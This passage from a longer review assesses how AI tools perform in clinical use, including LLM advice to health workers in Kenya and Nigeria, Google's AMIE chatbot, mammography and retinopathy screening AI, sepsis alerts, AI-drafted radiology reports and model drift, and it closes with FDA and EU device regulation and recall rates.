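Patient outcomes can stay the same even when better notes reflect better decisions. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care conditions get better without much treatment. The earlier study supports this, since its reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the records made without the tool, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused every failure, fewer than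 one error in 25 would have led to one. Some errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic or leaving blood pressure poorly controlled, do harm that would not appear within 14 days.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did, since clinicians could copy parts of the model's advice into the record. The trial found little difference between the two groups on measures that depend less on how the clinician writes, including correct use of antibiotics, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and treatment for it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

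Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, and an older rule-based system had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could talk about cases. Many of those without the tool had probably used it during the rollout, when clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red warnings over time. This decline suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool, and the control group may have retained some of what they learned.

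Clinicians also did not always act on the warnings. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232, so most of the disagreement was probably over advice they followed only in part.

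### A Nigerian study with a second examination

Reviewers of notes can judge only what the clinician wrote down, so Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had a physician examine the same patients. The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on basic and preventive care.

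A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on it, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Later the physician rated the health worker's plans from before and after the LLM's comments, unlabelled and in random order. The team also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Because of a software error, the order of the plans was not random in the first weeks, so the ratings cover only the 491 patients seen after that.

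Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the LLM's comments, and said in 95% of cases that the comments helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (by 2.5 percentage points), but included more tests that the physicians thought unhelpful.

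The laboratory results support the physicians' view. After the LLM's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, of which one (4%) was positive. Among all the patients tested for anaemia, 11% were positive, so choosing patients at random would have found more cases. Health workers also ordered 15 more urine tests, of which one was positive, and dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 were negative. Treatment for the three conditions did not match the test results any better than before.

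The LLM made almost four suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers hardly filtered the advice, following 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away. These shares are approximate because another LLM, GPT-5, classified the suggestions.

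### Chart review against on-site assessment

For 59 of the patients, Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to rate the plans from the written record, with two physicians reviewing each patient. The table shows how the LLM's help changed the ratings, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Rating | Academic reviewers, from the record | Physicians who examined the patient |
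|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −16 (−24 to −7) | −4 (−13 to 6) |
| Risk of short-term harm | −13 (−21 to −4) | −5 (−17 to 7) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8 (−13 to −3) | −7 (−14 to 1) |
| Judged the less harmful of the two plans | +25 (12 to 38) | −7 (−30 to 16) |

The academic reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients did not. The two groups differed most in the last row, where the 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. On long-term harm, they gave almost the same answer, and the physicians' result is not statistically significant mainly because it is based on half as many ratings. The team chose these 59 patients because their harm ratings were high or had changed sharply, so they do not represent the clinics' patients in general.

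Chart review is likely to favour an LLM because the reviewer and the LLM have the same incomplete information, so the reviewer cannot notice what the LLM missed. Suppose a woman has a fever, and the health worker does not ask whether it hurts to pass urine. The record shows only a fever, so the LLM suggests a better plan for a fever, and the reviewer gives that plan a higher mark because it fits the notes. A physician who asks the missing question learns that the woman probably has a urinary infection, which neither the health worker's plan nor the LLM's covers.

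Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but those about medicines hardly changed, so missing information explains only some of the gap.

The physicians on site may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the LLM often reminded health workers to treat. The academic reviewers, who had more training, saw these reminders as a substantial benefit. The physicians may have thought that treating blood pressure would do little for the problem that had brought the patient in, or doubted that the patient would keep taking the drugs. A physician who has just written a plan may also give a lower rating to any plan that differs from it.

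These results weaken the evidence from Penda, where physicians judged errors from the written record. The tool's largest effect there was on history-taking, where a fuller note is hardest to tell apart from better care. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records, and the models' ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did (13%). The models might rate notes more favorably when a model from the same family helped write them.

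Chart review can still catch mistakes visible in the record, such as a wrong dose or a prescription that does not match the diagnosis, and it costs far less than a second consultation for every patient. A large trial could use it for all visits and have a physician independently examine a random sample of the patients, which would show how reliable the reviewers' ratings are.

### A chatbot that interviews patients

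*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) at a large primary care practice in Boston. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. In the five days before an urgent appointment, patients typed answers to AMIE's questions, and AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became distressed or asked to stop.

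Of the 114 patients who began the conversation with AMIE, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. Supervisors never stopped a conversation on safety grounds. Brodeur and colleagues first reported that supervisors had stepped in in three cases, one of them because AMIE made a mistake about the date of an operation. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

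AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and its first suggestion was correct for 55 (56%). Three physicians established the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgment, often that of the doctor who had received AMIE's list. If the list influenced that doctor, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions.

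Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors could examine the patient and consult the medical record, and many had read AMIE's summary, while AMIE had only the conversation to work from.

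Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE. The study can show that such a conversation is workable in a busy clinic and which problems come up. For example, in 16 of 60 surveys the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript. Without a group of similar patients who went straight to their appointment, however, the study cannot show what difference AMIE made. Patients had a better opinion of AI afterwards, but they had volunteered, were paid and knew that a physician was watching. Most of the doctors who had read the summary found it helpful, but the study cannot show whether it made their diagnoses faster or more accurate.

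The study's small size also limits its safety result. If no serious problem occurs in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health problems and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

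In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and Included Health, an American healthcare provider, would run a randomised comparison of conversational AI with standard practice in online consultations across the United States. The study still needed approval from an ethics board at that time, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. The announcement does not give the number of patients or the main outcome. If treatment fails as rarely in these consultations as it did in Nairobi, the study would need tens of thousands of patients to detect even a 25% reduction in failures.

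## Studies of systems in routine use

Few trials can enrol as many patients as the Nairobi team would have needed to detect a modest effect on deaths. Screening programmes and hospital chains that already use a system see 100,000 patients or more in routine work, so researchers can study the system from their records. Such studies cover ordinary staff, patients whom a trial might exclude, and months or years of use. But nobody assigns the patients to AI at random, which can distort the comparison, as a German study of breast screening shows.

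### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German mammography study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination, and each could use either Vara's AI viewer or their usual viewer without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used the AI viewer. This group included 260,739 women.

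The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists could see the tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to the other viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss cases with colleagues. As a result, healthy women were more likely to end up in the AI group.

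| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 1,679 cancers in 260,739 (6.4 per 1,000) | 1,202 in 201,079 (6.0 per 1,000) |
| Tagged normal | 20 in 154,891 (0.1 per 1,000) | 25 in 107,164 (0.2 per 1,000) |
| Not tagged normal | 1,659 in 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 in 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |

The AI group's cancer detection rate was 8% higher than the control group's overall, and 25% higher among examinations not tagged normal, which included almost all the cancers. The overall difference is smaller because 59% of the AI group's examinations were tagged normal, against 53% of the control group's. If both groups had had the same mix of tags, the detection rates would have been about 6.9 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.6 in the control group.

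The researchers used propensity scores to correct for the tag and the pair of radiologists. A propensity score is the estimated probability that an examination would be in the AI group, given its characteristics. The analysis gave most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

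The raw recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, and correcting for the tag alone would widen the gap to about 47 versus 36. The conclusion that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment for radiologists, which assumes that the pairs who used AI most would have recalled more women anyway.

The team also ran the analysis with a placebo, which should have no effect, in place of the AI. The estimated effect was 0.8%, which they took as a sign that no bias remained. But the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of more than half the reported gain could remain.

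The safety net provides a more direct check on the estimated gain. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the alerts account for at most 0.8 of the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The types of cancer also differ, since in situ cancers were 30% of those found through alerts but about 60% of the estimated gain. Some of the gain may therefore come from chance or from remaining differences between the groups.

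Invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant, while in situ cancers rose by 68%. Overdiagnosis is therefore at least as much of a concern here as in MASAI. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

Other programmes have introduced AI in ways that leave radiologists less choice. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, software served as an additional reader alongside standard double reading, and cases it flagged could go to a further review. With each woman as her own comparison, the extra step found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%, and led to 70 more recalls. Before routine use began, the team raised the threshold so that the software flagged 7.4% of cases instead of 11.2%, because the site could not review more. *Over-detection and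 over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI and recalls fell by about a fifth. These figures compare two periods, so any other change between them could have contributed.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. The health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and the result could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle return a result in ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the software on 25,326 stored images from the Thai programme, all clear enough to grade.

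For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a deep learning system to read eye images. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images that they thought showed healthy eyes.

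The software ran on remote servers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For retinopathy that threatens sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both. Google partly funded the study.

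These figures do not account for patients who are referred but never see a specialist. Suppose the software cannot read the images of one patient in five, and half of those patients never reach a specialist. If the disease is as common among them as among the rest, the programme would find 0.8 × 91.4% + 0.2 × 50% = 83% of cases, slightly less than the specialists found from the photographs. Patients whom the software flagged but who did not attend would lower this figure further.

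Specialists' time is another limit. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for suspected disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. If the ministry met its 60% target and clinics everywhere referred the same share, they would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each retina specialist. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the study, leaves open whether the hoped-for benefits will appear, such as better attendance when patients get their results immediately.

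### Sepsis alerts judged by deaths

Hospitals know within days or weeks whether a patient with sepsis survived, so researchers can judge sepsis software by deaths, but few do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, found that only three of 11 studies had measured clinical results in practice. One was a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in Thailand, in which 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% without it. The other two were observational.

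*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

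Adams and colleagues (2022) compared septic patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Every patient had an alert, so the study measured the association between a prompt response and survival, not the difference between care with and without TREWS. Patients who get a prompt response may also differ from the others from the start.

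An invented example shows how this can create an apparent benefit. Of 1,000 septic patients, 700 have typical signs, and 10% of them die. The other 300 have a confusing illness, and 20% of them die. The alert has no effect on survival. Clinicians confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones within three hours.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
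| Typical signs | 560, of whom 56 die | 140, of whom 14 die |
| Confusing illness | 120, of whom 24 die | 180, of whom 36 die |
| Death rate | 80/680 = 11.8% | 50/320 = 15.6% |

The death rate is nearly four points lower after a quick response to an alert. Adams and colleagues could adjust only for differences between patients that were recorded, and a record may not show why a case was hard to recognise. Overstretched wards might also answer alerts slowly and give worse care in other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide a real benefit. The October 2026 commentary calls this study a "prospective multisite trial", although nobody was randomised.

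*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared septic patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, which warns nurses of possible sepsis. The study covered 5,065 patients in the 705 days before the alerts began and 1,152 in the 145 days after. The researchers reported a death rate 1.9 percentage points lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved in five months.

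The actual death rate fell by less than that, from 10.3% to 9.5%, which could easily be chance. The remaining 1.1 points come from a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. Some rise is plausible, since the alerts ran from December to April and the forecast allows for season and for how ill patients were. But the forecast was based on only two earlier winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the study had no hospital without the alerts to compare over the same months.

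The alerts may also have changed who counted as septic. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, and an alert prompts staff to order both. The number of septic patients per day rose from 7.2 to 7.9. If the extra patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, they would lower the death rate without the alerts saving anyone. In the extreme case that none of them died, the rate among the others would be 10.5%, about the same as before. However, the patients' average severity was similar in the two periods, which counts against this explanation, and winter may account for the extra cases.

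Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%, and it rose at both hospitals. More complete early treatment is a plausible way for the alerts to save lives. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when a nurse answered the alert by saying they would notify a doctor. But a nurse is more likely to give that answer when the patient looks infected, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS.

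### Aneurysms that radiologists did not report

In September 2026, researchers at the American hospital group Northwell Health reported a test of Aidoc's FDA-cleared aneurysm detector on 3,856 CT scans of brain arteries from routine care. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the software's sensitivity was 84.6%, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists. It found 55 aneurysms the radiologists had not reported, which the researchers describe as a 39% increase in detection.

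These percentages imply that the radiologists found about 141 aneurysms and that both sensitivities were calculated from a total of 196 (141 plus 55). That total would leave out any aneurysm that both the radiologists and the software missed, so the true sensitivities are probably lower. The software missed about 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found and raised about 46 false alarms, compared with 11 for the radiologists.

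The radiologists did not see the software's output, so the gain would be 39% only if they accepted every correct flag. In the hospitals studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots that software flagged. If the Northwell radiologists rejected the same share of correct flags, the gain would be about 27%. The health benefit is harder to estimate because many aneurysms never burst and treating them carries risks.

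### Reports drafted by AI

Some newer systems draft the whole radiology report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a system that Northwestern University's hospital group had built for its own X-rays. Radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. Their average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, a 15.5% reduction. Reporting times did not change among similar radiologists who had no drafts.

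Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, rated 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy between those that had and those that had not. The reporting radiologists' edits to a typical draft amounted to about a third of its words for chest X-rays and nearly two thirds for other X-rays.

As in the German study, the radiologists could choose when to use the software. The comparison group consisted of each radiologist's most recent consecutive X-rays before the drafts were introduced, while the AI group included only X-rays for which the radiologist chose to use a draft. If they chose drafts more often for simpler X-rays, that would explain part of the 29-second difference.

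A study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore found a much larger time saving with commercial software. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), the median time per chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and from two minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. But the eight radiologists first read the 1,054 X-rays in their daily work, then reread them with AI after a four-week break, without the pressure of live care and with a different computer system recording the times. The researchers did not test accuracy, so the study cannot show whether 12 seconds is long enough to notice what the software missed.

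Time savings may also depend on the hospital. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that software for lung nodules on CT could lengthen report writing at first, while staff adapted. Lasting savings appeared at only one of two hospitals.

Someone has to check AI drafts for errors. In the developers' own evaluation, *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 4.6% of the drafts had a critical error, compared with 3.0% of the original reports. At a hospital that reads 145,000 chest X-rays a year, as Changi does, that gap would mean about 2,300 more reports with a critical error if radiologists signed every draft unchanged. In a study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted AI reports in only 70.5% of ratings and radiologists' reports in only 73.3%.

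The most favourable accuracy figures come from a vendor, Aidoc, which in November 2026 released preliminary results for First Read, an investigational product that drafts reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved the product. They found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% with it and 4.8% without.

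Blinding stops the reviewers' opinions of AI from affecting their ratings, but the two sets of scans and radiologists may still differ. The results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who tested a different model and whose 800 reports were too few to detect a difference of one or two percentage points. Confirming Aidoc's figures would require an independent study that randomly assigned scans to be read with or without a draft.

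### Drift after installation

Drift is dataset shift that develops over time at a hospital already using a system. A new scanner can change how images look, and a new coding rule can change what a laboratory value or diagnosis in the record means. Updates also change the software. During the German study, Vara's product had ten updates, three of which changed the AI models, so its results are an average over several versions. Late data can also cause errors. Northwestern's group also ran a silent test of alerts for collapsed lungs, and the software flagged six X-rays that its own rules should have excluded, because patients' locations and earlier reports had reached the record late.

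*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that when COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, the Epic model's daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate. But it greatly increased nurses' work, which led to the pause at Michigan.

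A hospital can check a sepsis model's accuracy directly because the outcome is soon known. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) describes how San Diego monitors COMPOSER. A dashboard checks that incoming data stay within set limits, and staff calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. If either falls too low, a plan agreed in advance requires retraining. With about eight septic patients a day, a two-week estimate of a sensitivity near 80% has a margin of error of about seven points, so a gradual five-point drop would take months to confirm.

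As a safeguard, COMPOSER also labels a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk when the patient's data look unlike its training data (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). A rise in the share of indeterminate cases would be an early sign of drift.

Mammography programmes have to wait much longer, because interval cancers can take two years or more to appear. In the meantime, they can monitor the software's outputs. Vara set its thresholds to tag 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. A typical site in the study screened about 2,000 women a month, enough to measure the share tagged normal to within about two percentage points. It found only about 12 cancers a month, so a monthly estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error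 of about 20 percentage points.

If a new scanner shifts all the scores, a programme can move the threshold until the software flags the same share of women as before. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023) developed an automatic version of this correction that does not require diagnoses. It assumes that the mix of women being screened has not changed. If more women were attending for the first time, when cancer is more common, the correction would wrongly cancel out a real rise in risk.

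Monitoring the software's outputs can also miss the most dangerous kind of drift, in which it starts to tag cancers as normal. Screening finds cancer in about six women in 1,000. If the software began to tag half of those cancers as normal, the share of examinations tagged normal would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice in a month. A programme therefore still needs to link its records to later cancer diagnoses.

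A successful alert can make its own accuracy appear to fall. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with an alert would develop organ failure without early treatment, and that early treatment prevents it in ten of them. The alert's positive predictive value for organ failure then drops from 40% to 30% because the alert worked. If a hospital retrained the model on these patients, the model would learn to classify people like those ten as low risk and might stop flagging them. A hospital could avoid this by silencing the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients and measuring accuracy on them, but those patients would miss a warning that might have helped.

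## Approval, purchase and local checking by hospitals

Most hospitals buy their AI systems from companies, which must satisfy a regulator's rules before they can sell a diagnostic product. The US regulator, the FDA, publishes a summary of most of its decisions. These summaries are the largest public record of how companies test their products before sale.

### American routes to market

In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI products in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) are for radiology. None of the listed devices uses generative AI or an LLM. The list is incomplete, as the FDA has warned, because staff compile it from public information such as AI terms in device summaries. Devices reach the list by three main routes.

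| Route | Used for | What the company must show | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness in its own right | 40 (2%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence, often from trials | 21 (1%) |

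A 510(k) application compares a new device with an existing one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Companies often support the application with a test on stored cases, such as the one in which the haemorrhage detector at Emory had a sensitivity of 93.6%, but they need not run a new clinical trial. The retinopathy system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested in primary care had no predicate and took the De Novo route. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can use that device as their predicate.

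Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that the predicate may have had no rigorous clinical testing, so small risks can build up over generations of devices. Suppose a first device has a sensitivity of 90%, and reviewers accept each successor as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two points below that of the device before it. The fifth successor could then be accepted with a sensitivity of 80%. About a third of the AI devices cleared by this route descend from devices without AI.

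### What the summaries contain

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the summaries did not make clear whether there had been a study. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not include a design for the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies reported data by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

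Testing at more than one hospital has become more common, but prospective testing has not. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract study designs from 1,227 device summaries. The share mentioning several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with a prospective study stayed near 10%. These figures are approximate. In a check on 78 devices, human readers agreed with 82% of the model's "prospective" labels. A study at several sites is also not necessarily an external validation, because the same hospitals may have supplied training data.

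The studies are often small. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 participants among the summaries that gave a sample size. If 30 of 300 participants had the disease, an observed sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the gap between the haemorrhage detector's performance in its clearance file and at Emory.

Very few companies measure what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome. These are probably undercounts, because the team took trial numbers from the companies' FDA summaries and searched for other studies by device name, which could miss trials that began after clearance or used another name. But even if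 ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of the total. The shortfall matters less for software that only sharpens an image or measures an organ, since nobody would run a trial on deaths for it.

### Decision support that escapes review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of device regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), both by law firms, describe the test. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

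1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

All software that reads medical images fails the first condition. AMIE, the chatbot that interviews patients, would fail the third because it also gives advice to patients. A tool such as AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes, might qualify if it explained its advice well enough.

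The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can check advice can tell good advice from bad. The experiments described earlier give little support for this assumption. In Kano, health workers accepted the LLM's helpful and unhelpful suggestions about equally often.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026. It had previously read the third condition as covering software that offers a list of options, so software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law. Such software is therefore still legally a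 device, and later FDA leadership could resume enforcement without new legislation.

Covington also reports a more favourable position on software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's own findings. Software that drafts a report from the image itself, as the systems in the previous section do, still fails the first condition.

The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). On the same day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*).

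LLMs that do count as devices have no settled regulatory path yet. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposed assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first on benchmarks and then by confirming their performance in clinical use. Comments closed on October 19. Confirming performance in clinical use would matter a great deal, because multimodal models can answer many benchmark questions with the images removed.

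### Updates to a cleared model

A company that changes a cleared device in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. Models need more frequent changes than most devices, so in December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans. The plan is part of the company's original application and describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model for new makes of scanner and release an update only if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%.

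IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10%) had such a plan. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, say that nobody has yet measured how the plans affect which devices reach the market. If a device has a plan, the version a hospital is using may no longer be the one it tested.

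### European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Before such software can carry the CE mark, an independent company called a notified body checks the manufacturer's file, including the clinical evaluation. Manufacturers can base that evaluation partly on published studies and data from similar devices.

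Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, so researchers cannot easily repeat the American audits there. Antonissen and colleagues had to search the literature instead.

Europe has, however, certified an LLM-based tool for clinical use. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that Prof. Valmed, which uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and papers, received a CE mark as a class IIb medical device in 2025.

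The AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body. Manufacturers must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028.

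### Recalls

Windecker and colleagues studied 903 devices. By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically a little over a year after the FDA's decision. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared recall rates in the same group of devices.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
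| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
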